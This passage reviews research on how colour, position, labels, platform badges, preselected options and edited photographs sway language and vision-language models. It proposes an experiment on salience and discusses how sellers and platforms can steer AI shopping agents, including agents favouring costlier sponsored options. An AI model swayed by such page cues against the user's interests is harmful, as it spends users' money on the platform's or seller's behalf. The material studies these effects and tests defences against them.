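Colours can have associations as well as affecting how easy words are to see. Ide and colleagues also asked the models whether short sentences containing both praise and criticism were positive, neutral or negative. They scored these answers 1, 0 and −1 and compared coloured words with the same words in black. Printing the positive words in green or blue raised Qwen2-VL-7B's average score by up to 0.42, and printing the negative words in red lowered it by up to 0.48. The two LLaVA models' scores hardly changed.

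This could reflect an association of green with good and red with bad, or it could reflect prominence, because the coloured words also stood out from the black ones. The researchers looked for associations more directly in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. In CLIP, green moved pictures of single words towards "good" but blue moved them away from it, so an association like CLIP's doesn't explain why blue also raised Qwen2-VL-7B's scores. A clearer test would print the negative words in green, which should lower the score if prominence is responsible and raise it if the model associates green with good.

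*What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023) found that one mark can both direct a model's attention and carry an association. Drawing a red circle around something in a picture made CLIP focus on it, presumably because people often use red circles this way online. The circle also made CLIP more likely to describe a person as a criminal or a missing person.

### Irrelevant pictures and investment choices

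*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) used pictures that had no bearing on the choice to test associations. Eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either gained or lost $10. A good stock had a 75% chance of gaining $10, and a bad one had a 25% chance. Each model played 100 rounds of six choices, and the stock stayed good or bad for the whole round.

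The models could learn from the stock's past payoffs. After *k* gains in *n* choices, the correct probability that the stock is good is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 3^(*n* − 2*k*)).

After two gains in a row, for example, the probability is 90%. The stock's average payoff is 10*p* − 5 dollars, which is higher than the bond's only if *p* is above 80%.

Before each choice, the models saw a picture and described the memories it brought to mind. Zheng told them that the pictures had nothing to do with the investment. Volunteers had rated the 691 pictures from very negative to very positive, and Zheng divided them into ten groups by rating. Moving up one group raised the chance that a model would choose the stock by 1.68 percentage points. The models' estimates of the probability that the stock was good barely changed and stayed close to the correct ones.

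Timing may explain part of this difference. The models chose right after describing the picture, but gave their estimates only after seeing the stock's latest payoff. When Zheng asked for the estimate right after the picture, the pictures had a small but significant effect on estimates, though still much less than on choices.

The models probably did not take the pictures as messages, because Zheng had told them to ignore the pictures, and even pictures of sport and weather had an effect. Zheng argues that the pictures work through the memories they bring up. The model was more likely to choose the stock when it described the same picture more positively. However, the description stayed in the conversation, so the model may have responded to its own positive text without recalling anything else.

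In a second experiment, without pictures, Zheng trained copies of GPT-4o-mini on invented restaurant reviews, positive for some copies and negative for others. Those trained on positive reviews chose the stock 51% of the time, and those trained on negative reviews chose it 42% of the time. With invented financial news, the figures were 59% and 34%. Associations from restaurant reviews can therefore affect investment choices, though related material has more influence. The pictures in the first experiment had less effect on the GPT-5 models than on older ones.

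Associations could explain how the parts of salience theory that depend on memory work. Bordalo and colleagues also argue that context affects choices through what people recall, and Zheng draws on their work. Sun and colleagues' cues about treats could work similarly, by bringing to mind occasions when people buy the better version.

The contrast part of the theory fits the investment results poorly. The pictures left every payoff unchanged, so they can't have changed the contrast between payoffs. The stock's loss is also $13 away from the bond's $3 payoff, while its gain is only $7 away. Salience theory therefore predicts that the loss will stand out and the models will choose the stock too rarely, but they chose it far more often than their own probability estimates justified.

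### First options and favourite labels

A tendency to choose a certain position or label can look like a preference even when the options are equally good. Satla and Nagaraj asked models to choose between the meaningless labels ZK, MP, RV and QT, and varied their order. One version of Cohere Command chose RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever it appeared. Grok 3 chose the label listed first all 50 times.

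Researchers disagree about whether models respond more to labels or to positions (*GYROval*, 2026), and the answer seems to vary between models. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model judging pictures still chose the first one 51.8% of the time after the researchers replaced the letter labels with arbitrary codes, compared with 27.8% by chance. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models favoured early options in long lists even when the numbering ran backwards. However, across 711 combinations of model, task and labels, Satla and Nagaraj found that models favoured the first option in 266 and avoided it in 211.

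*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) suggests that asking which item a model would "select first", instead of which it prefers, might strengthen a preference for names early in the alphabet. An experiment on highlighting therefore has to ask the same question with and without the highlight.

Order can also override colour. When Ide and colleagues put the praise in one half of a longer text and the criticism in the other, Qwen2-VL-7B followed the second half every time, regardless of the colours. The same model had responded most strongly to colour in the short sentences.

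When a list is sorted by popularity, the effects of popularity and position are hard to separate. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) acknowledges that, in its experiment with songs, a preference for early positions might explain part of the apparent response to other listeners' recommendations. The researchers suspect that this part is larger in people than in models.

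Balancing the order prevents position from favouring the marked product, but it can also hide a model's tendency to choose by position. A model that always picks the first option will choose the marked product exactly half the time, as if the mark had no effect. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that, in comparisons between texts by people and texts by models, the order decided the choice for 40% of the items in the typical run. Researchers can detect this by showing every pair in both orders and checking whether the choice stays the same.

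The price study also measured the value of being listed first. With two identical products and no cues, the first position was worth 1.0% of the price for GPT-4o, 14.0% for GPT-4o mini and over 80% for Nova Micro. Position also changed the value of the cues. For Jev, very strong social proof on headphones was worth over 26% when the product came first but only 4.2% when it came second. An average over both orders would therefore poorly predict what Jev buys from a page with a fixed order.

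A habit of choosing by order might itself be an effect of prominence, since the first item on a page can attract attention, as a frame can. But prominence can hardly explain a preference for the label RV wherever it appears, because RV does not stand out from ZK, MP and QT.

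## An experiment that would tell the explanations apart

The experiment proposed here could separate most of these explanations. A model has to buy one of two products for a user. Product A has a quality of 20 and costs $10, and product B has a quality of 30 and costs $20, the same values as the two wines in the shop. An undistorted buyer has no preference between them.

These prices are a bad starting point for testing marks, though. Price is already the more salient attribute of both products, so salience theory predicts that the buyer chooses A without any marks. In the basic theory only the ranking of the attributes matters, so making price more prominent would change nothing. Adding $10 to both prices, for $20 and $30, makes price and quality equally salient for each product. Salience theory, focusing and relative thinking then all predict a tie, so most of the tests start from these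 prices.

### Marking the prices

Suppose the researchers print B's price in bold red and change nothing else. If the red type makes price the salient attribute for B, then at δ = 0.7 price gets a weight of about 1.18 and quality about 0.82. B's value falls from 0 to about −11 while A's stays at 0, so the model should choose A. If the model instead treats the red type as an endorsement or a sign of a sale, it should choose B more often.

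Marking only A's price in red is just as useful. If the model reads the mark as an endorsement, A would gain. Salience theory gives each product its own weights, so the mark should make A's price count more against A and help B. But the mark might also lead the model to give price more weight for both products, and A would then gain because B's price is higher.

Researchers should report the results for marking A and marking B separately. *A Cue's Hidden Price* averages over which product carries the cue, which works well for endorsements. Here, averaging could hide a general increase in the weight on price, because the marked product would gain when it was A and lose when it was B, and the two changes could cancel out.

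If marking a price makes the model give price more weight, marking both prices should favour A, since A's value falls to about −7 and B's to about −11. If the model reads a mark as an endorsement, the two marks should cancel out. However, the model might take two red prices as a hint that the user cares about price, which would also favour A.

To deal with such hints, the prompt can state that a computer program chose at random which prices to print in red. A model that reads the red as a hint should then ignore it, while any effect of prominence should remain. Because this announcement mentions the marks, comparison prompts should include one of the same length saying that the shop chose them. If marking B's price still helps B after the random announcement, a learned association between red prices and bargains is a more likely cause than salience, which predicts that B will lose.

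Legibility is harder to rule out because it can produce the same results as salience. If a model working from a screenshot can barely read the prices, B's $30 price will do little to make it less likely to choose B until that price is printed in bold. The researchers therefore need to repeat the test with every word large and clear. They should also try marking B's stock number instead of its price. If the mark works as an endorsement of B, it should work about as well on the stock number as on the price, but it should not if it works by raising the weight the model gives to price.

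### Changing the numbers

The test of diminishing sensitivity adds $40 to both original prices. As with the wines, salience theory predicts a switch from A to B, and the two range theories predict no change if the model has to buy something.

Adding a third product, C, tests the range theories. A costs $20 and B costs $30. C has the same quality as B, 30, and costs either $40 or $80. Relative thinking predicts that adding C will help B at either price, and focusing predicts that it will help A if the model seriously considers C. Salience theory predicts that it will help B only if C costs between $30 and about $51, so it should help B when C costs $40 and A when C costs $80.

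The table shows which product should gain under each explanation. A dash means no change, and an asterisk means the prediction needs an assumption beyond the published theory. The legibility column assumes the prices are hard to read at first.

| Change | Salience | Focusing | Relative thinking | Endorsement | Legibility | Order habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark B's price | A* | – | – | B | A | – |
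| Mark A's price | B* | – | – | A | B | – |
| Mark both prices | A* | – | – | – | A | – |
| Say that the marks are random | Marks still work* | – | – | Marks stop working | Marks still work | – |
| Make all text large and clear | Marks still work* | – | – | Marks still work | Marks stop working | – |
| Add $40 to $10 and $20 | B | – | – | – | – | – |
| Add C at $40 | B | A | B | – | – | – |
| Add C at $80 | A | A | B | – | – | – |
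| Swap the order | – | – | – | – | – | Depends on position |

Ease of comparison, which is not in the table, also predicts a gain for B whenever C is plainly worse than B. To separate it from relative thinking, researchers could give C a quality of 25 and a price of $30, which leaves the ranges of quality and price unchanged. Relative thinking then predicts no effect, while ease of comparison and salience theory both predict a gain for B.

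The researchers could also test a decoy meant to help A. With A at $50 and B at $60, where salience theory already predicts B, they could add a product of quality 10 at $50. This widens the quality range, so relative thinking predicts a move to A. In their 2013 paper, Bordalo and colleagues prove that a decoy whose value for money is no better than A's cannot bring a salient thinker back to A, as long as B's quality and price stay above average. They cite a 1995 survey by Heath and Chatterjee, which found that decoys typically raise people's demand for high-quality goods but not for low-quality ones.

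### How prominence and contrast combine

The salience predictions about added dollars and added products follow directly from the 2013 theory. The predictions about marks need a further assumption, because the formula for prominence in the later review by Bordalo and colleagues doesn't cover a red mark on a price that the buyer can already see. The table assumes that the mark adds to the price's salience before the buyer ranks the attributes. The group's 2025 model adds prominence to contrast in this way, but it deals with judgments of probability.

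Prominence might multiply contrast instead. With C at $40, the average price is $30, the same as B's, so the contrast of B's price is zero. If prominence multiplies contrast, marking that price leaves its salience at zero, and B keeps the advantage it gained from C. If prominence adds to contrast, a mark that adds more than 0.059, the contrast of B's quality, makes price salient and shifts the choice to A. A weaker mark wouldn't change the choice in either case, so the researchers should first check that the mark can change the choice when A and B are the only options.

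The 2013 version also assumes that the weights add up to a constant, so extra weight on price reduces the weight on quality. The review also describes a 2020 version in which an attribute's weight is its salience, so a more salient price need not reduce the weight on quality. Both versions predict that B loses when its price is marked. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary quality as well as price and estimate the model's sensitivity to each, as in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*.

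### Controls

The prompt should never call the products "A" and "B", because models can favour the letter A whichever product it labels. The researchers can rotate several sets of labels, or ask for the product's name instead of a letter, as Kim and colleagues do in one version of their supermarket test. Each product should also appear in every position equally often.

A price sweep avoids the ceiling on choice rates. The sweep in *A Cue's Hidden Price* only raises the price of the product with the cue, so it can't measure how much a cue harms a product. Since salience theory predicts that marking B's price will harm B, this experiment has to both raise and lower B's price, for example from $26 to $34 in steps of $1. Changing B's price also changes its contrast, so the experiment should compare marked and unmarked pages at the same prices.

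Researchers should read the logits where they can and otherwise draw repeated samples. But repeating the same prompt doesn't show whether the result depends on its wording. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2026) asked four open models to choose between a five-hour flight for $200 and a two-hour flight for $350. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised one model's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 43.8% to 53.1%, which changed its preferred answer.

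Mohammadi also tested a verbal highlight by changing "costs $200" to "costs only $200". In the original question, this had exactly the same effect on that model as the invisible characters. But adding "only" to 1,024 equivalent versions of the question raised the probability of the cheaper flight in 347, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248. Testing just one version could therefore have shown an effect in either direction.

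The experiment therefore needs many wordings, which the researchers should choose before seeing any results. It also needs many products. The bootstrap intervals in *A Cue's Hidden Price* come from only six pairs per condition, which can make them too narrow, according to the paper. Thirty pairs, two orders, two sets of labels, nine prices and 16 wordings would take 17,280 prompts for each row of the table, or several times that for models that have to be sampled.

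The products should be new, so that the model can't recognise the wines or toasters from published experiments. Their quality is hard to fix. The prompt could state that B is worth $30 to the user, but a capable model may then just subtract the price from $30. With ordinary descriptions, the researchers have to estimate each product's quality from what the model will pay for it, and salience may affect those estimates too. It would be sensible to run both versions and give more credence to effects that appear in both.

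People should see the same pages as the models, because earlier human experiments on ranges disagree with one another and can't supply a benchmark. Each participant should see only a few pages, since a person who saw every version would soon notice the red prices changing. The analysis should therefore compare the average result for people with the average result for a model.

### Attention weights and human attention

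Choices alone may not show how a mark works, so researchers might also look inside the model, starting with its attention weights, the numbers its attention component computes. If the weights on B's price rise when the price is shown in red, that may not mean the price has become salient to the model.

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, give a good reason to resist this. A model has many attention heads, each computing its own weights. The researchers studied these heads in 17 models, using sequences such as AAABAAA, where the next item should be B. Some heads gave the most weight to the item that stood out, such as the single B, and their weights tracked changes in where people looked.

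These heads mattered little for the answer. Llama-3.1-70B got 71.5% of the questions right, and still got 63.5% right after the researchers removed the 800 heads that most resembled this pattern, about 16% of the total. Removing 800 heads at random typically cut accuracy to below 50%, and removing the 800 that contributed most to correct answers cut it to zero. The result shows that a model can attend to what stands out without relying heavily on it, though heads of this kind might matter more when a model chooses between products than when it completes a pattern.

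How closely a model's attention matches human gaze also depends on the task. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares a Gemma model's attention weights with where people looked in the same pictures. The average correlation was 0.63 when both the people and the model were searching for something, but only 0.13 when both were viewing freely. For a Qwen model, the free-viewing correlation was 0.41. Free viewing is closer to the bottom-up attention in salience theory, because no search goal directs the eye.

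Even a close match with human gaze may mean little. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares four small models with 49 people viewing 200 pictures. The models whose attention best matched human gaze used an older design, and their attention was diffuse and hardly changed with the task. The models built on transformers, as most current models are, matched gaze less well, but their attention was sharper and changed more with the task.

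### Attribution scores

Attribution scores estimate how much each word of a prompt contributed to the answer. Researchers often call them saliency scores, though they don't measure how much a word stands out.

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested these scores by hiding a password in a long irrelevant text and asking the model for it. When Llama-2-7B answered correctly, nearly all the score should have gone to the password sentence, the question and the system instructions. With a text of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the best existing method gave these parts only 21%. With 10,000 tokens, the existing methods gave more than 90% of the score to irrelevant text in the two other models tested. The researchers' own method did better but still gave the relevant parts only about 15% at that length.

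The test may be slightly too strict, because it relies on irrelevant text having no influence, and the invisible characters in Mohammadi's flight question had some. But it is hard to believe such characters could account for most of the score in a task that only requires finding a password.

Mohammadi's scores show a different problem. They are Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing credit. The method starts with a blanked-out prompt and fills in the words one at a time, in many different orders. A word's score is the average change in the log odds of the answer when that word is added. In one model's answer to the flight question, the two prices and two travel times received only 11.2% of the credit. The word with the largest share was the letter "B" in the instruction to answer A or B.

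This doesn't mean the model ignored the prices. Whenever one flight was at least as good on both attributes and better on one, all four models chose it with a probability above 90%. Removing the $350 from the full question changed the log odds by 1.5, although its Shapley value was only −0.03 and had the opposite sign. The Shapley value is an average that includes many prompts with most of the words missing, where a price on its own means little. So even if B's price gets more credit when it turns red, its decision weight may not have risen.

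### Changing the model's internal state

Changing something inside the model and observing how its choice changes gives stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues did this with a prompt that contained three contradictory passwords, of which the model favoured the first. As they increased the model's attention to the second password, that password's probability rose from about 14% to about 40%, and it became the model's answer.

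The same intervention could test whether the red prices work by drawing the model's attention. Researchers could leave the page unmarked, increase the model's attention to both prices, and see whether A gains as it does when both are red. If it does, extra attention to the prices is enough to produce the effect. To find out whether the red marks work this way, researchers would also have to cancel the extra attention on a marked page and check whether the effect disappears.

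Another method is steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal values while it runs. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between gambles and looked for internal values that predicted which gambles it preferred. Adding the resulting vector made the model take more risks, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. A vector built from the difference between words about risk and words about safety had little effect on its choices.

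A vector for the weight on price should therefore come from choices in which that weight varies, not from words such as "cheap" and "expensive". If red type works by raising the weight on price, adding the vector to an unmarked page should make the model more sensitive to each dollar of price, even for products that weren't used to build the vector. Subtracting the vector from a marked page should undo the marks' effect.

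The effect of highlighting may not come from a single component. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) traces anchoring, a related bias in which an irrelevant number pulls a model's estimate towards it. Connections between components explained this bias better than individual components did, and the relevant pathways differed between model families and changed with instruction tuning. An explanation of how red prices affect one model might therefore not apply to another.

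For models that write out their reasoning, researchers can change the reasoning instead. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models what to deal with first in scenes such as a cat jumping safely onto a carpet while a porcelain cup falls towards a tiled floor. Models often chose the cat, sometimes after correctly stating that the cup was at greater risk. In two models, they found no reliable difference in attention to the relevant facts between these cases and those in which the model chose the object.

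Editing the reasoning had a much clearer effect. When Li and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that people or animals come before property, four models chose the person or animal 19 to 38 percentage points more often than with a neutral sentence of the same length. When three Qwen models had written such sentences themselves, replacing them lowered the rate by 10 to 15 points. In the shopping experiment, researchers could remove any mention of the red price from a model's reasoning and let the model continue. If the mark no longer affected the choice, its effect probably depended on what the model had written about it.

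A steering vector can change an answer without recreating anything the model does naturally. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) recommends comparing the steered state with the one the model reaches by itself, and checking that the model's later computation uses the changed value as the explanation predicts. For the red prices, researchers should compare the steered state with the state that real red type produces. They should then raise B's price by a few dollars and check that B's lead in logits falls by the same amount under steering as under real red type.

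## What this means for agents that read pages others control

In the experiment proposed above, researchers decide which prices to print in red, but on a real shopping site the seller and the platform make such decisions, and the user who pays may never see the page.

Sellers write the titles and descriptions, supply the pictures and set the prices. The platform chooses the order of the products, awards badges and may tick an option in advance. The user controls little besides the agent's instructions. The company that runs the agent chooses the model, how long it reasons, and whether it works from text or a screenshot.

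That company can have its own interests. Drecksler's *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* describes a Princeton and University of Washington study in which 23 models booked flights while the platform's incentives conflicted with the user's interests. Fifteen of them favoured a costlier sponsored option in more than half of cases. Cleaning up the seller's page does not protect against this kind of bias.

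When the influence does come from the page, the right defence depends on the mechanism. Suppose an agent keeps buying headphones with a gold "best-seller" badge. Giving it the page as plain text will end the effect if it is responding to the gold, but not if it is responding to the claim, because the words will still be in the text. If badged products usually come first, the agent may be responding only to their position.

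The mechanism also determines whether rules designed for human shoppers work for agents. A rule requiring fees to appear in large type works through prominence. It might help an agent that struggles to read small print in a screenshot, but it does nothing for one that reads the page's text, where all type is the same size. That agent would still miss a fee that appears only at the checkout. A rule requiring advertisements to carry the word "Sponsored" works through meaning, so it can affect both kinds of agent.

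### Eight products in a mock shop

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, researchers built a mock shop to measure how agents respond to what sellers and platforms control. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as toothpaste or office lamps, in two rows of four. For each trial, the researchers shuffled the products, assigned tags at random, and varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. The agent saw a screenshot and had to buy one product for a typical person. In the August 2025 test, each of three models made about 3,750 to 3,950 choices.

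The researchers then fitted a score for each product that adds up the effects of its position, tags, rating, reviews and the logarithm of its price. This gives another way to calculate a price-equivalent. If a feature adds *b* to the score and the logarithm of price has a weight of −*c*, the seller can multiply the price by e^(*b*/*c*) without losing sales. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 and *c* is 1.623, so the factor is about 2.13, a price rise of 113%.

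| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | +92% | +64% | +138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" tag | −8% | −14% | −11% |
| Tag saying that few are left | −5% | −6% | −14% |

Each negative figure is the price cut a seller would need to make up for the tag. The last tag had a statistically clear effect only on Gemini.

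The largest figures are less certain than they look because the researchers mostly changed prices by less than about a third. A figure of 113% depends on the same formula holding for much bigger changes. Position also seems less powerful when measured against ratings. Being in the top row has about the same effect as an extra quarter of a star for Claude Sonnet 4, an eighth of a star for GPT-4.1 and less than a tenth for Gemini 2.5 Flash. That can easily decide between similar products, but it won't make up for a product being bad.

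Within the top row, GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the second and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. If a platform sells the top-left spot to advertisers, the spot's value therefore depends on the model, and the "Sponsored" tag that comes with it reduces that value.

A later version of the study, which includes Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, still reports that models penalize sponsored products and strongly favor products the platform endorses, and that position effects differ between models.

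### Telling the agent what to ignore

The researchers repeated the test with the products as a plain text list, without pictures or layout. They also tried two changes to the agent's instructions. In one, they told the agent to ignore position and judge products by their title, price, ratings, reviews "and perhaps tags". In the other, they added that the user was price-sensitive.

The table shows how much each feature multiplied a product's odds of being chosen from the text list. For position, it compares the place each model chose most often with last place.

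| Model and feature | Standard instructions | Ignore position | Ignore position, price-sensitive user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, first place | 7.5 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Overall Pick | 12.7 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1, first place | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1, Overall Pick | 11.3 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, third place | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Overall Pick | 23.9 | 5.9 | 2.5 |

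Telling the agents to ignore position reduced the position effect but didn't remove it. The same instruction reduced the effect of the Overall Pick tag far more, even though it mentioned the tag only with a "perhaps". This would make sense if the agents treat the tag as a message but respond to position out of habit. An agent can give a message less weight, but it may be unable to notice or correct a habit.

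Mentioning that the user was price-sensitive had a much larger effect. A 10% price rise then cut a product's odds of being chosen by about 46% to 60%, compared with about 20% under the standard instructions. In Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, the weight on ratings fell to about a third of its earlier value or less. Less randomness in the models' choices can't explain this, because it would have raised the weight on ratings as well as price.

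### Preselected groceries

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on two other things a platform controls. They adapted an experiment in which people shop at an online grocery store for a meal with friends. The store has six categories, such as bread and coffee, with two products in each. The agents used a web browser to choose one product per category and confirm the order.

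The researchers ran 3,600 agents on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For a third of the agents, the store had already selected one product in each category. For another third, it described one product as having the category's highest customer satisfaction. The rest saw neither. Half the agents in each group reasoned at length before acting, and the other half had reasoning switched off. Each product was favoured for half of the agents, so the favoured product should be chosen 50% of the time if favouring it had no effect.

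| What the store did | Chose the favoured product, no reasoning | Chose the favoured product, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 49% |
| Selected it in advance | 92% | 86% |
| Said it had the highest satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning redirects the influence instead of removing it. The pattern is statistically clear, but the increase in compliance is only about 2 percentage points because the agents already complied almost every time. The averages also hide large differences between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 84% of preselected products without reasoning and 48% with it, about the rate expected by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the preselected product every time.

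These agents followed both kinds of influence more than the people in the original experiment did, but their response to the satisfaction label is hard to call a mistake. They had only a picture and a brief description of each product and no information about the user's tastes, so higher customer satisfaction was a good reason to choose one loaf over another. The researchers treat the label as social influence, but it is also evidence of quality.

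Preselection is more worrying because it gives no information about the product. It may not work through salience, either. An agent can leave a ticked box alone, even one that doesn't stand out, because changing it takes an extra step or because the agent assumes the shop or the user ticked it for a reason. An experiment could separate these explanations by making every option equally easy to select and by telling some agents that the shop preselects products at random.

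### Edited pictures

Sellers also control their photographs. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) started with 100 pictures each of products, houses, hotels and job candidates. They instructed an image-editing model to make the pictures more appealing without changing the product, place or person shown. Some edited versions came from a single request, and others came from an automated series of edits that used a model's comments on each edit to plan the next.

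Nine vision-language models then chose between pictures at different stages of editing. They saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers set aside answers that changed with the order. The table shows how often four of the models and people chose pictures from each stage of the most successful of three editing methods. Choosing at random would give 50%.

| Chooser | Original picture | Edited once | Edited repeatedly |
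|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 22% | 57% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27% | 53% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 54% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 57% | 67% |
| People | 29% | 59% | 66% |

The models and the people responded to about the same degree, so these results don't support the idea that models are unusually easy to sway. They suggest that much of what photographers know about appealing to people also applies to agents. The human figures come from 64 participants, so small differences between the rows mean little.

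The edits may have changed more than the presentation. Some gave a hotel better furniture or a house new outdoor amenities, which would be good reasons to choose it if they existed. The researchers asked two people to match each original picture with its edited version, and both got it wrong for only 11 of the 400 pairs. That shows that the hotel was still recognisable, but not that the edited picture showed the same features. An agent that picks such a hotel may be weighing the evidence sensibly and still be misled by false advertising.

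This is different from the yellow frame on the supermarket shelf, which made a product stand out without improving it. A defence that strips out frames and colours would leave a misleading photograph intact. The models in this experiment saw no prices or ratings, so the results don't show how much more an agent would pay for the hotel with the better picture.

### Which defence fits which mechanism

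| What sways the agent | Defence | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| The look of the page | Plain structured data, or evened-out pictures | Partly |
| Weights that change with context | Stating the user's priorities | Yes |
| Marks that it reads as messages | Checking where a claim comes from | Only indirectly |
| A habit of choosing by position | Shuffling, or asking in several orders | Mostly outside shopping |

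An agent given structured data receives a list of named fields, such as price and rating, instead of a designed page, so a yellow frame can't influence it. But the lists in the mock-shop study still included fields for "sponsored", "overall pick" and scarcity, and the products still appeared in an order. By the same calculation as before, the Overall Pick tag offset a price 2.7 to 3.5 times as high in the text list, compared with 1.6 to 2.4 times in the screenshots. Removing the design therefore increased the tag's influence, perhaps because the agents had less other information to go on.

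Whoever designs the list of options an agent reads decides which marks reach the agent. According to Drecksler, private companies are writing competing standards for shopping by AI agents, including one from OpenAI and Stripe and another from Google and Shopify. If a standard includes a field for endorsements, the platform has an effective way to influence the agent's choice, whatever the page looks like.

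Plain data also leaves out the pictures, which an agent may need to choose a lamp or a hotel. Cherep and colleagues tried to keep them by having a model even out irrelevant visual differences between two pictures before the choice. Three rounds of this brought the models' choices closer to an even split than one round did, but the edited pictures kept an advantage. Among people, three rounds reduced the share choosing the edited pictures from about 74% to 55%. One drawback is that the method also changes the original pictures to look more like the edited ones, so the agent judges a hotel by a photograph that neither the hotel nor the platform supplied.

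Stating the user's priorities has the best evidence. One remark about price nearly eliminated the Overall Pick effect in two of the three models. But it also made those models give ratings much less weight, which the user may not have wanted. Calling the user "price-sensitive" doesn't specify how much quality they would give up to save a dollar. A maximum price and a minimum rating might be safer, though the researchers didn't test such limits.

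Checking where a claim comes from makes sense when the agent reads a mark as a message. Agents already do this a little. The word "Sponsored" makes them less likely to choose a product, and the agents that Cherep and colleagues tested in ABxLab largely disregarded expert recommendations for users who distrusted experts. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that platforms label preselected options and social claims in a form that software can read, so that an agent could discount them. They haven't tested this, and it depends on platforms labeling their own persuasion honestly. The agent could make a stronger check by looking outside the page, for example by opening Wirecutter to see whether a toaster is its top pick.

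Shuffling the products is fair to sellers on average because none of them keeps a fixed position, but the choice each user gets still depends partly on luck. LechMazur (2026) asked models to compare two lightly edited versions of a story, then swapped the order. The median model changed its decision in 45% of the pairs where it had a clear preference, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66%. The rate should be lower for products that differ more than these versions did.

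Asking in several orders and comparing the answers is better than shuffling once, because it exposes choices that depend on position. For eight products, an agent could use eight queries, rotating the list so that each product takes each place once. Subtracting a fixed bonus for first place would take fewer queries but be less reliable. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) reports that the position a model favours can depend on how good the options are. When comparing pairs of résumés, Llama 3 8B favoured the first candidate if both were strong and the second if both were weak.

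More reasoning may also reduce the habit. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected the final choice mainly when the models reasoned less. Reasoning also weakened the pull of the preselected product in the grocery experiment. In Wadi and Ma's sessions, however, agents were less likely to open listings further down the page and least likely to open those in the middle, so shuffling what an agent has already read can't help products it never looked at.

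### Useful signals and who controls them

An agent that ignored every signal on the page would shop poorly, since it would miss ratings and reviews. Platform endorsements can be useful too, because a platform that wants customers to return has some reason to endorse good products.

As with the best-seller mark on the headphones, a badge becomes a problem when the agent pays extra for it. For a $20 lamp, the Overall Pick tag was worth about $18 to Claude Sonnet 4 and $28 to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The page already shows the price, the rating and the number of reviews, so a badge would have to be remarkably informative to justify that premium. The mock shop assigned the tag at random, and a real platform could award it to whichever product earns the highest commission. Agents could not detect either practice.

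*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a more extreme case, in which agents score products by quality, price and position. Position can add up to 1.30 to a score, while the whole range of quality and price adds only about 0.15. With two products, the worse one in the best position would beat the better one about 76% of the time. In such a market, whoever sets the order largely decides what people buy. But the size of the position effect is an assumption of the simulation, and the mock shop gives reason to doubt that position matters this much in general, since a quarter of a star there was enough to offset the effect of being in the top row.

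Sellers have less control over an agent's choice than platforms do, at least through wording. In the mock-shop study, the researchers had a second model rewrite the title of one product on each page, using only the product's real features. This raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewritten titles made no statistically clear difference. One new title for a mousepad raised its share by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, but by 5.3 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

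A seller who finds an effective change gains more from it than they would with human shoppers, because agents running the same model have much the same shopping habits. The advantage may disappear when the model is updated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the model went from slightly avoiding the top row to favouring it, and some products lost about 25 percentage points of market share although nothing on the page had changed. Companies that deploy agents would also need to repeat their safety tests after every update, because such shifts can make earlier results invalid.

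Agents therefore have the most reason to follow page signals in small decisions between similar products, and the least when doing so means paying more or accepting lower quality. A user could instruct the agent to use badges to break ties but not to justify a higher price. The price-sensitivity results suggest that models would respond to such a rule, but it would need testing, because agents only partly followed the equally clear instruction to ignore position.
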